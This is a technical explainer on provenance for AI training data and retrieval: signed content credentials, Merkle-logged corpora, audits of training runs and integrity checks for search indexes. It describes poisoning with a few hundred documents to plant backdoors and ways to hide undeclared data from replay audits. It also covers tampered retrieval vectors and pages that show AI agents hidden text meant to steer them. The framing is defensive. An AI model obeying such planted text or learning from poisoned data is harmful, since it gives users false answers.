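Some outcomes are far more common than others, so the 20 combinations are not a success rate. Microsoft expects most files to end up with no usable record until C2PA is more widespread. Its analysis assumes that an online service with strong security created and signed the file. An ordinary offline camera gives less assurance, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software that writes the manifest.

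### When the credential and the watermark disagree

An attacker can remove the credential from an AI-generated picture and sign the picture again with a stolen certificate, adding a claim that a camera took it. This is worse than only removing the credential, because anyone who checks the picture now finds apparent evidence that it is genuine. Validators can reject the certificate if its owner has reported the theft, but Golaszewski and colleagues showed that some don't check for revocation.

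If the attacker forgets to remove the watermark, the watermark will contradict the new credential. But in Microsoft's sequence of checks, a validator that finds a valid manifest doesn't need to look for a watermark, so it would miss the contradiction. The list of 60 combinations also omits a valid manifest paired with a watermark that leads to a different record, though Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive. A developer who wants to keep disguised AI images out of a training set should check both the manifest and the watermark.

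When a watermark conflicts with a picture's signed credentials, the watermark detector may be wrong. Suppose a collection has one million genuine signed photographs and 100 AI images with false camera credentials. A detector that wrongly flags one photograph in 1,000 would flag about 1,000 genuine ones. If it caught 86 per cent of the fakes, as Gaussian Shading did after ordinary processing, it would also flag 86 fakes. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged pictures would be fake, so a conflict is a reason to investigate a picture but not to reject it automatically.

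An attacker can also make a genuine photograph look synthetic without forging anything. In one of Microsoft's examples, the attacker uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, such as erasing a small object. The tool accurately records that AI was used to edit the picture and adds its watermark. If the attacker posts this version and the platform displays only a general AI label, people may conclude that the whole scene was invented. Alternatively, the attacker can have an AI tool generate a close imitation of the photograph. A detector will correctly identify the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker can use that result to cast doubt on the original.

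Microsoft suggests that checking tools show which part of a picture changed and a thumbnail of the earlier version. A viewer could then see that the flood was in the photograph before anyone used AI on it. This works only if the full manifest survives, so a platform that reduces it to a label helps the attacker.

To avoid discarding such photographs, a developer's filter for AI images could read the list of edits and look for an earlier manifest from a camera. If it found one, the developer could try to get the original and keep that.

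## Check the record before training, and tie the data to the model

A developer has to check a page's provenance record before text extraction makes the record useless. After that, the developer's own records have to connect each cleaned document to its original, the documents to the finished corpus, and the corpus to the model. The first two connections need only hashes, signatures and careful bookkeeping, but connecting the corpus to the model is still a research problem.

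### From arrival to finished corpus

Suppose a crawler brings in the health agency's dose page with a signature, a timestamp and a log receipt. The developer could process it like this:

1. Check the signature against the bytes as they arrived, and confirm that the certificate belongs to the agency and is still good.
2. Check the timestamp, which should not be later than the crawl.
3. Check the log receipt, and confirm that enough independent witnesses signed the tree head.
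4. Mark the page "verified", "no record" or "failed".
5. Store a hash of the original bytes with the address, the collection time and the results of the checks.
6. Whenever a program filters, merges or rewrites pages, sign a statement of what went in, what came out, and which program and settings did the work.
7. Build a Merkle tree over the final documents, get the root timestamped and enter it in a public log.
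8. Have the training program recompute the root before it loads any data.

If a page fails the check, the developer should download it again, since the publisher may have updated the page and forgotten to update its sidecar. If it fails again, the developer should set it aside and tell the publisher, rather than treat it as an ordinary unsigned page.

The statements in step 6 form a chain if each includes Merkle roots for its input and output. If one billion pages went through Olmo 3's cleaning steps and shrank in the same proportions, the first statement would record a drop to 154 million. Removing exact copies would leave 51 million, removing near-copies 39 million, and cutting repeated passages 38 million. If the agency's page were missing at the end, an auditor could find the step that dropped it and rerun that step's program to check whether the output matches.

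When deduplication finds several copies of a page, the developer can keep the verified copy with almost no extra work, even if another copy is newer.

Rewriting is harder to check. If a developer uses an AI model to rephrase pages, the agency's signature no longer covers the wording, and the model may have changed 5 milligrams to 50. The statement should record the model, its instructions, and the hash of the original page, so someone can compare the two versions.

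### Pages without a record

The strictest policy is to admit only verified pages. The table shows how many of one billion pages would remain under this policy, if verified pages survived cleaning at the same rate as the rest.

| Share of pages with a verified record | Pages admitted | Documents left after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | 38,000 |
| 2% | 20 million | 770,000 |
| 10% | 100 million | 3.8 million |
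| 50% | 500 million | 19 million |
| 90% | 900 million | 35 million |

For web text, the real share is probably near the top of the table. Even where signing is available, few people may use it. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, lets publishers sign their uploads, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* reports that the feature is used for fewer than 2 per cent of the site's models. The surviving pages would also be unrepresentative, since large publishers would probably sign first and small sites and forums last.

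An attacker who signs their documents could also get past this policy, since one signed site could supply all 250 needed for a simple backdoor. Limiting the number of documents per signer would force the attacker to set up more sites.

A developer who can't give up that much text could train on a random sample of the unsigned pages. If the training program includes each unsigned page with a probability of one in ten, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents has to get about 2,500 into the pool. By the earlier estimate, an attacker who plants comments would have to try 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. The developer still loses nine tenths of the honest unsigned text.

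Quarantining unsigned pages loses less data. The developer holds them for a few weeks, fetches them again, and admits those whose text hasn't changed. This would catch a break-in that the owner soon repaired, but not a planted comment that nobody removed. It also delays news and other pages that change often.

Extra screening has a different weakness, which is that it can miss poisoned pages. If an attacker planted 2,500 pages and the filter caught 90 per cent, 250 would get through. Wrongly flagged pages are a smaller problem, because a developer could discard them and lose little text. With 2 per cent coverage, 980 million pages would need screening, and a filter that wrongly flagged one clean page in 1,000 would flag 980,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent of the text.

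The most practical policy is probably to vary the rules by training stage. Pretraining needs more text than verified sources can supply, so the developer would have to accept unsigned pages and screen them. Fine-tuning uses far less data, and a handful of bad examples can do harm, so a developer could reasonably refuse any example its contributor hasn't signed.

### Formats for the record

C2PA's guidance for AI extends content credentials to datasets and models. A dataset's manifest can list the hash of every file, and a model's manifest can name the dataset as an input ingredient. A checker could then trace a model to its dataset and on to any original manifests. Listing a billion pages individually would be unwieldy, so a developer would do better to pack them into larger archive files and list those.

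*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes signing the finished model and recording the signature in Sigstore's public log. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in through a service such as Google or Microsoft to get a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The computer signs the model's hash, records the signature in the log and can then delete the private key, so there is no long-term key to steal.

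Hashing takes nearly all the time. In the tests, Llama 3.1 405B (2.3 terabytes) took 32 minutes, of which signing and logging took 0.6 seconds. Gemma 2B, a small model, took 1.4 seconds in total.

A developer could record the model's hash and the corpus root together in an AI bill of materials, a published list of the components that went into a model. The root has to be computed from the documents' text. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds its Merkle root from document IDs, so someone could rewrite a document without changing the root unless each ID is a hash of the text.

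### Why "nothing else" is harder to prove

With any of these formats, a developer could sign a clean corpus, train on it plus a few hundred undisclosed documents, and publish a valid record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that checking its ledger doesn't show whether the training ran as described.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* suggests a way to answer questions about particular documents without publishing the corpus. The developer uses a secret key to compute each document's position in a Merkle tree. If the health agency asks about its dose page, the developer proves where that page would belong and whether that position is filled, without revealing any other document. In a test with 100 million entries, building the tree took 96 seconds and each proof took tens of microseconds.

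These answers are useful only if the committed list matches what the model trained on. An "empty" answer also covers only one exact version of a document, so a copy with one comma changed could still be on the list.

Showing that a developer used a particular document is easier than showing that they used nothing else, because the checker knows what to look for and doesn't have to rule out documents that nobody has named. Similarly, a receipt can show that someone bought milk, but showing that they bought nothing else takes a complete record, such as a bank statement with an opening balance, a closing balance and every payment in between.

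A complete account of training has to cover every update, the small change to the weights after each batch of data, from the starting weights to the final ones. It also has to rule out data hidden in the starting weights or in the training program. The order of the data matters too, because an attacker can steer a model by reordering harmless examples.

### Statistical tests

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that developers give a trusted auditor a full transcript of training, including the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The auditor then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

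Their main test relies on short-term memorisation. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the effect fades as training goes on. The auditor samples the data that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints. For each passage, the auditor subtracts the model's error on the passage from its average error on unseen text. The difference should jump at the later checkpoint, but it won't if the developer invented the checkpoints or skipped much of the data.

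The method derives the order and starting point from a hash of the dataset to stop developers from choosing convenient ones. Changing one bit of the data would produce a completely different order, so a developer couldn't easily find a second, innocent-looking dataset to fit the finished model.

Choi and colleagues tested attacks on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and saw the same memorisation pattern in models of up to one billion parameters. With a 1 per cent sample of the data, the new tests added 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training.

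The memorisation test can't find secretly added documents, because the auditor has no copy of them to test. When the researchers added 5 per cent undeclared computer code to one segment of the training, the test showed nothing unusual. But the weights changed more than expected in that segment, and retraining it from the previous checkpoint exposed the difference. The researchers acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations.

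### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a calculation was correct without showing them the private data in it. For training, it could show that a committed corpus and a declared program produced certain weights, while keeping both the corpus and the weights secret. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the general method, which works roughly like this:

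1. The developer commits to the data and the weights.
2. The developer writes the training step as a large set of equations, and commits to every intermediate value in the calculation.
3. The checker picks random numbers, and the developer has to give answers that fit both the equations and the commitments. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages usually supplies the random numbers, so nobody has to wait for a live exchange.
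4. Anyone can check the finished proof in a few seconds or less.

The random numbers catch false claims because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the developer sends a wrong polynomial, a random point will expose it unless the point is one of those few. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2²⁵⁴ possible points, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The same technique can check a sum with 2³⁰ terms, such as those in large matrix multiplications, in 30 short rounds of questions.

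Liao and colleagues applied this to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one update on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one graphics processor. Producing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

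Xia and colleagues estimate that such a proof takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the training step. At that ratio, hardware that completed a training run in a month would take about 83 years to prove it. The ratio could be higher for training a whole model from scratch, which changes all the weights instead of a few small matrices.

The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also replace the usual decimal arithmetic of AI training with integers or fixed-point numbers, which can affect the model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that their approximations made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Their system also commits to the data's sources, licences and preprocessing, and can limit how much each source contributes. They report 17 to 31 seconds per update, but this is hard to compare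 with the other figures because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

If a developer proved every update from known starting weights, the proof would rule out secret additions. But fine-tuning proofs start from an existing model, so anything its makers added earlier remains hidden.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) reduces the computation needed by proving less. It connects a model to an approved, signed dataset without proving each training update. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to that data. This is evidence that the developer used the dataset, but the model could also have seen other data.

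*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove how well a finished model does on a test, but not how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test passages, and the developer proves the model's score. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations. An auditor could use the method to test for a suspected backdoor, but one who doesn't know the trigger would probably see a normal score.

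The order of events matters in any such audit, because developers who know the test data before they commit to a model or dataset can prepare one that passes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes with formal security guarantees and found that most either didn't specify when the auditor reveals the test data or assumed that the developer's data or model could be trusted. In ZkAudit, a scheme described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first commits to the data and weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request further calculations, such as a count of the pages from a certain site.

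### Logs with random replay

Repeating a small random sample of the updates costs much less than proving them all. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that does this while the model is training:

1. The developer fixes the training program and the starting weights, and registers the run with the checker.
2. At each update, a recording program takes fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimiser's state. The optimiser is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight, and its state is the running information it keeps for this.
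3. A random-looking number, which the program computes from the record so far, decides whether to check that update. The developer can't predict it.
4. If the number selects the update, the recording program runs the declared step again and compares the results.
5. The program signs each record and links it to the previous one.

The checker then goes through the finished log without doing any training. The log also contains short fingerprints of every stretch of text, so someone with a passage can check whether the declared data included it.

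For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, checking 1 per cent of the updates added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. In tests with added, removed or substituted text, the system detected nearly every attack large enough for meaningful poisoning. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the training run, which gave the random checks many chances to find one.

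An attacker could instead concentrate the changes in a few updates. If the system checks each update with probability *p*, and a check always exposes a false one, the chance of catching a developer who altered *k* updates is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Altered updates | Chance of detection, checking 1% | Chance of detection, checking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1%** | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
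| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents total 250,000 tokens, so they would all fit in one of the 491,520-token updates that Choi and colleagues used. An attacker who put them all in one update would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, but would probably be caught if they were spread over 250 updates. Packing them together might weaken the backdoor, but Liu and Sharma did not test this.

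The formula is also slightly optimistic. A secret batch of data normally changes the optimiser's state, which the replay compares in full. But Liu and Sharma's security proof gives a much weaker guarantee against a change that affects only the weights and is designed to preserve the weights' fingerprint. Their attempts to train a model to evade the fingerprint succeeded only when they also damaged the model.

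Developers must not be able to retry in secret. A developer who altered 100 updates would pass 37 per cent of the time, and so would usually pass within three attempts. The design counts an abandoned run as a failure, but that works only if the checker knows about every run. Developers could register each run in a public log before it starts.

The system's most doubtful assumption concerns the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma's formal proof allows for a cryptographic guarantee that this program ran correctly. Their fast version instead disguises the program's code and assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate it. They asked an AI agent to forge a log, and it failed after eight hours, but they did not do a full professional security audit.

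They also limit the size of the training program, since a developer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it. They rely on the checker to inspect the starting weights, which is easy if the weights come from a published random number but much harder if they come from another company's model.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Largest model tested | Added cost | Main assumptions | Would it expose a small secret addition? |
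|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters for attacks | 1.3% of training computation, plus any retraining | The auditor may see the data, code and weights | Usually not |
| Proof of every fine-tuning update (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the original step | The cryptography is sound and the original model is clean | Yes, if made during fine-tuning |
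| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations measured | The developer commits before seeing the test | No |
| Log with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The developer can't tamper with the recording program | **Rarely, if it is confined to a few updates** |

### What this means for secret additions

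No method here can show, with a reasonable amount of computation, that a large model trained on a committed corpus and nothing else. Replaying randomly chosen updates can only put a probable upper limit on how much data a developer added. Checking 1 per cent of updates would catch a developer who altered 300 updates about 95 per cent of the time. At the batch size Choi and colleagues used, 300 updates have room for about 147,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Passing the check is therefore useful evidence that a developer did not secretly train on a large library of copyrighted books, but weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

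An auditor can improve the odds of catching undeclared data by also replaying updates that look unusual, such as those where the weights moved further than expected. An attacker could avoid unusually large updates by removing as much declared data as they added, but the memorisation test might then reveal that declared data was left out.

Fine-tuning is short enough to check in full. Based on Liao and colleagues' timings, proving 1,000 updates on one graphics processor would take 34 to 69 hours, or 77 to 223 hours if every update needed new commitments. An auditor with access to the data could instead repeat the fine-tuning with about as much computation as the original run. The result should match exactly on the same hardware, as it did in a small test by Liu and Sharma. On different hardware, the auditor has to accept small numerical differences, and a careful attacker might hide a change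 among them.

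## Check the record when a system looks things up

Provenance records are easier to use in retrieval than in training, because the system has the source documents at hand when it writes an answer. It can check ten documents instead of a billion, replace any that fail with the next result, and show the user where each came from. If an authority revokes a publisher's certificate, the system can reject that publisher's pages the same day, whereas a model trained on them would need retraining. But these checks cover only what the system looks up, and the model can still answer from what it learned in training instead.

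### Ten passages for one question

Suppose a user asks for the dose of a drug, and the system searches an index of our one billion pages. A lookup with full checks could go like this:

1. An embedding model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index already holds a vector for every passage, and the system picks the ten passages whose vectors are closest.
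2. The system confirms that each passage is part of a page it has stored.
3. It hashes each page and follows the inclusion proof up to the root. At 30 hashes per proof, that makes 300 hashes.
4. It checks the publisher's signature on each page, which makes ten signature checks.
5. It compares each page's date with the oldest date it will accept for this kind of question.
6. It replaces any passage that fails with the next best one.
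7. It gives the model the ten passages, each labelled with its signer and date.

All ten pages lie under one root, so the system has to check the root's timestamp and log receipt only when the index changes.

The 300 hashes take well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, and hashing ten whole pages of 100 kilobytes each takes about two milliseconds at 500 megabytes a second. For the signatures, *MemLineage* (2026), a design for protecting the notes that AI agents keep between tasks, reports about 80 microseconds to verify one entry and 718 microseconds to verify and label eight. At the eight-entry rate, ten passages would take about 0.9 milliseconds. The whole check takes about three milliseconds, compared with 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for a typical call to a large model.

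This assumes the keys and proofs are already on the system's computers. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed receipts between AI services, reports 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds per check, including key downloads, but the test ran locally. Fetching keys from ten publishers across the internet could take longer than running the model, so the operator should collect them in advance.

The operator should also store the tree's intermediate hashes, so that the program doesn't have to rebuild the tree for each proof. In the *MemLineage* tests, producing an inclusion proof took 16 microseconds for a log of 16 entries and 299 microseconds for a log of 256. The time rose 18-fold while the number of levels in the tree only doubled, which suggests that the program rebuilt the tree each time. At that rate, one proof from a log of a billion entries would take about 19 minutes.

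### From the passage back to the page

A publisher signs a whole page, but the index cuts it into passages, and a passage alone won't match the page's hash. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) describes a solution for recordings. The publisher cuts a recording into chunks, builds a Merkle tree over them and signs the root, so a listener can check one chunk without the rest. Each entry in the tree also covers the recording's identifier and the chunk's position, so a listener can detect a chunk that has been moved. For a web page cut into 16 passages, this would add four hashes per passage, or 40 for the ten results. *MerkleSpeech* uses fingerprints that tolerate small changes in the audio, but text would need hashes that match only exact copies.

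Publishers can't know how each search system will split their pages, so it is simpler for the index to keep the full signed text and record where each passage starts and ends. The checker can then cut the passage from the signed text and compare it with the one the system retrieved.

A correctly linked passage can still mislead. If the health agency's page says "50 mg a day" under the heading "Doses that have caused poisoning", that passage reads like advice without the heading. The system should keep headings with their passages.

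### Vectors that don't match their text

The search ranks passages by their vectors, so an attacker who alters a vector can change which questions bring up a passage without touching its text. Wanger (2026) surveyed seven widely used vector databases and search tools in *VectorSmuggle* and found that none checks the integrity of stored vectors by default. The study is mainly about thieves who hide stolen data in vectors. Statistical detectors caught many crude alterations but did no better than chance against small rotations of the vectors from five embedding models.

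Wanger proposes VectorPin, a signed record for each vector that contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. Changing a single number in the vector changes its hash, so a full check detects the change. This protection follows from the design, and Wanger supports it with software tests rather than a trial against attackers. The design also allows a faster check at lookup that verifies only the signature. That check would pass an altered vector with its old record attached, and the operator would discover the change only at the next full audit.

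Checking the results also can't reveal that a relevant page is missing from them. If an attacker alters the vector of the agency's dose page so that it no longer matches questions about the dose, the system never retrieves the page and so never checks it. Only an audit of the whole index would find the alteration.

Wanger acknowledges several other limits. Someone who steals the signing key can sign any vector, and an insider can get a bad vector signed when it first enters the index. If an attacker changes the text before the embedding model processes it, the record will be valid for the false text. Someone can also copy a record and its vector into another collection, unless the record identifies the entry it belongs to.

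*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies an attack by an insider. Some publishers send text to small offline devices together with ready-made vectors, because computing the vectors on the device is slow. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes for 950 passages. The publisher's signature covers both the text and the vectors, but it doesn't show that each vector was computed from the passage it comes with.

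The device can recompute a vector and compare it with the one it received. But different processors give slightly different results, so a checker usually accepts vectors that are close enough, and an attacker can exploit this tolerance.

Search systems commonly measure closeness by the angle between two vectors. Suppose the question's vector is 40 degrees from the right passage's vector and 45 degrees from that of the closest wrong passage, a margin of 5 degrees. If the checker accepts any vector within 8 degrees of a passage's correct one, an insider can rotate the wrong passage's vector to 37 degrees from the question's, and that passage will rank first. With a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, the insider can only rotate it to 42.5 degrees, and the passage stays second. The attack works whenever the margin is smaller than the tolerance, so an operator can calculate the share of questions at risk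 without running the attack.

The table gives this share for one embedding model on 3,648 questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Tolerance | At risk if the attacker knows the exact question | At risk if the attacker knows only other questions about the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 degrees | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| 8.1 degrees | 74.9% | 21.7% |
| 18.2 degrees | 99.6% | 62.2% |

For these questions, some altered vector could change the top result, but the new result isn't always harmful. To measure the harm, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a note claiming that the collection didn't contain the requested information. With a tolerance of 2.6 degrees, the note reached the model for 2 per cent of questions, and correct answers fell from 75 to 74 per cent. With a tolerance of 25.3 degrees, which they derived from a compressed version of another embedding model, the note reached the model for 94 per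 cent of questions, and correct answers fell to 39 per cent.

Large indexes often compress their vectors, which can shift them by tens of degrees, so a checker has to tolerate shifts that large. In a compressed index of 57,638 documents, the researchers altered vectors for 60 target questions. All 60 passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the questions.

The remedy is to compare the compressed values exactly. Compression rounds numbers so coarsely that the small differences between processors' results usually disappear. The checker computes the vector from the text, compresses it and compares the result with the publisher's version. It then stores its own version, even in borderline cases where it accepts a neighbouring value from the publisher. This method accepted every honest vector in the tests and caught all 60 altered ones.

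The checker has to run the embedding model on every passage. This took 73 seconds for 1,745 passages on the Raspberry Pi, using a smaller model than in the 29-minute case. That work should be done when passages enter the index. A web search operator that computes all its own vectors doesn't have the insider publisher's problem, but it still has to protect the vectors afterwards.

### Old copies

The signature on an old copy of a page stays valid after the publisher corrects the page. If the agency changed the dose yesterday and the index still holds last week's copy, that copy will pass every check except possibly the one on its age. An inclusion proof can't show that a newer version exists. If the agency registers its corrections in a public log, the system can look up the latest entry for the page's address. Otherwise, the system has to fetch the page again or show the user the date of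 its copy.

Outdated search indexes seem to be common. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 4,121 web addresses cited by OpenAI's deep research tool. About 6.6 per cent led to pages that had existed but were no longer available. They attribute such dead links to partly outdated search indexes.

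### Pages made for AI systems

Fetching the live page solves the problem of age, but a site can recognise an AI system and serve it a different page from the one its user would see. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They sent requests that differed only in the program named as the sender. Requests under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses, received the same page as an ordinary browser on 74 per cent of sites, a refusal on 21 per cent and a different page on 5 per cent.

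Most of the refusals seem to be meant for impostors. Anthropic's real page fetcher, which connects from the company's published addresses, received 77 per cent of the 180 pages that were blocked for the researchers' imitation of it. Many of the altered pages weren't specific to AI either, since a bot with an unknown name got a different page on 2.9 per cent of sites.

Chen and colleagues rarely found text written only for AI systems. After reviewing the candidates by hand, they identified four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's page. One, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it gave every AI program, but not in the page it gave browsers and a program identifying itself as Google's search crawler. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a more dangerous version, in which people see a harmless page and AI agents see a malicious one.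 Chen and colleagues could have missed some cases of this because they tested only one company's real fetcher and compared only text.

A signature would not expose such a page, since the publisher can sign both versions. A system could instead fetch the page again as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the AI version. It would have to allow for normal changes between visits, because a simple comparison flagged 7.2 per cent of sites even when both visits came from the same browser. Chen and colleagues fetched each page several times to learn how much it normally varied, which cut false alarms to 0.9 per cent.

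Some differences are deliberate and useful. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes servers that send AI agents a page in Markdown, a simple text format. This can cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent. But the Markdown version has different bytes, so the web page's hash and signature won't match it. The publisher would have to sign the Markdown version as well and register both under the same address. An auditor could then check that both give the same dose. That check matters because Chen and colleagues found 19 sites whose Markdown version contained text addressed to AI systems. Three of these sites tried to steer the model, including one from a company that told AI assistants how to describe it.

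### A citation is not a verified link

AI search tools usually list their sources, which can make it seem that someone has checked them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All four return source citations with retrieved material, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the documents it searches. The review appeared in September but used documentation from 22 May, so it would have missed later or undocumented features.

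Ansari describes the citations as model-generated, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the answer, and the address may be invented. Rao and colleagues found that, across ten models and research tools, 3 to 13 per cent of cited addresses didn't work and had no record in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed. This error is easy to fix with a link-checking tool. When three models could use one, fewer than 1 per cent of their final citations led to confirmed dead links.

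More often, the link works but the page doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, over 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. Longer searches made this worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent.

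An AI judge scored these claims after the researchers checked 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so it may have counted claims that the citation wasn't intended to support. Newer models may do better.

A verified link comes from the search program instead of the model. The program numbers each of the ten passages and keeps a record of its page, hash and signature. When the model cites passage 4, the program attaches that passage's record. It rejects any number that wasn't among the ten. The user then knows that the passage came from the agency's signed page and that the model received it.

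The link doesn't show that the model read the passage correctly. If the passage says 5 milligrams and the model writes 50, the link is still valid. Someone has to compare the model's sentence with the passage, but they can use the exact text the model received, even if the live page has since changed.

### Recording each lookup

An operator that keeps these records can later find every answer that relied on a page. *MutMem* (2026) describes such a log for the stored memories of AI agents. Before releasing an entry, the program checks its signature, certificate and content hash, and withholds the entry if any check fails. It then builds a Merkle tree over the results in the order it returned them, and records the root in a signed ledger. A web search operator that did the same could warn users whose answers were based on a page later found to be poisoned. The detailed records would have to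 stay private because they reveal what people asked.

Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), in *Aegon*, propose a record that publishers and auditors could check as well. It would work like this:

1. The AI company asks a broker for a licence to use a page. The broker issues a signed token and enters the transaction in an append-only ledger.
2. The publisher checks the token, serves the page and reports the page's hash to the ledger.
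3. The AI company's software signs a further record when it fetches the page, cuts it into passages, computes their vectors, retrieves a passage and cites it. Each record carries the transaction's number.

Nobody has measured how fast this would be. Baskaran and colleagues set targets of under 10 milliseconds to check a token in 95 per cent of cases and under 5 milliseconds to write each record, but they leave the measurements to a later paper. Even at the target speed, writing 20 records one after another, for ten retrievals and ten citations, could take up to 100 milliseconds, so the software should write them after it sends the answer.

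The ledger also depends on honest reporting. The AI company can leave out a record, or copy the text into a training set outside the system. The designers rely on contracts and audits to deter this. Users of the ledger also have to trust the broker, which holds the signing key.

The broker would fetch 5 per cent of the licensed pages itself and compare its hash of each page with those from the publisher and the AI company. This could expose a site that serves AI systems a different page, provided the broker visits as an ordinary browser. But pages that change at every visit would also fail the comparison, and the design lets the broker switch off the checks for publishers with such pages.

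### Should signed pages rank higher?

*TrustRAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system that ranks documents by both relevance and verified credibility. A cruder policy would give every signed page a bonus, for example by scoring each page at 0.8 times its relevance, plus 0.2 if it has a valid signature. The table shows the scores of three invented pages about the drug under this policy, and then under a version that limits the bonus to publishers the operator has approved for medical questions.

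| Page | Relevance | Score with a bonus for any signature | Score with a bonus for approved signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's small site, correct and unsigned | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Pill seller's site, false and signed | 0.90 | **0.92** | 0.72 |
| Health agency's page, correct and signed | 0.85 | 0.88 | **0.88** |

If any signature earns a bonus, the seller's false page moves from second place to first for the price of a certificate, and the pharmacist's page drops from first to last. If only approved signers get the bonus, the agency ranks first and the seller last. The signature then only identifies the publisher, and the operator is responsible for deciding whom to trust on which subject.

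The system still ranks the pharmacist's page below the agency's, which does no harm when both give the right dose. But the agency may have nothing on an unusual question, such as how the drug interacts with a rare herbal remedy. If the system accepted only signed pages, only the seller's would be left. The system should therefore keep relevant unsigned pages and tell the user that nobody has verified their origin.

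Neither policy helps if an intruder takes over the agency's signing system and changes the dose from 5 milligrams to 50. The altered page keeps its score of 0.88 and ranks first among approved signers, with the agency's name beside the wrong dose.

Software that checks for contradictions may miss an altered fact. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used an AI model to screen for altered facts, and it scored 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored so low because it tended to treat a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. A simpler test that looked for near-copies of existing passages scored 0.998, though an attacker can defeat it by rewriting the whole passage.

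Their earlier design for signed updates offers a stronger defence. An editor can add a passage with one key, but several editors must sign to change or delete an existing one. An intruder with a single key could add a page with the wrong dose but could not replace the old page, so the system would find two conflicting pages from the agency. It could show the user both, with their dates, instead of choosing the newer. That would also make a genuine urgent correction visible at once, alongside the older advice it contradicts.

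## Get publishers, platforms and developers to take part

A search system can compare two signed versions of the health agency's page only if the agency signs its pages, and few publishers do. Many earlier web security systems began with the same problem. Some spread to most sites within a few years, while others with equally sound cryptography fell out of use. The outcome depended largely on who paid, who benefited, who could enforce the system and how much harm a mistake caused.

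### Two systems that spread

Website owners had to do almost nothing to take part in Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities did the logging, so owners who renewed a certificate as usual got a logged one. The authorities and the log operators, above all Google, paid for this. Site owners and their visitors benefited. In September 2015, for example, Google used the logs to discover that one of Symantec's authorities had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

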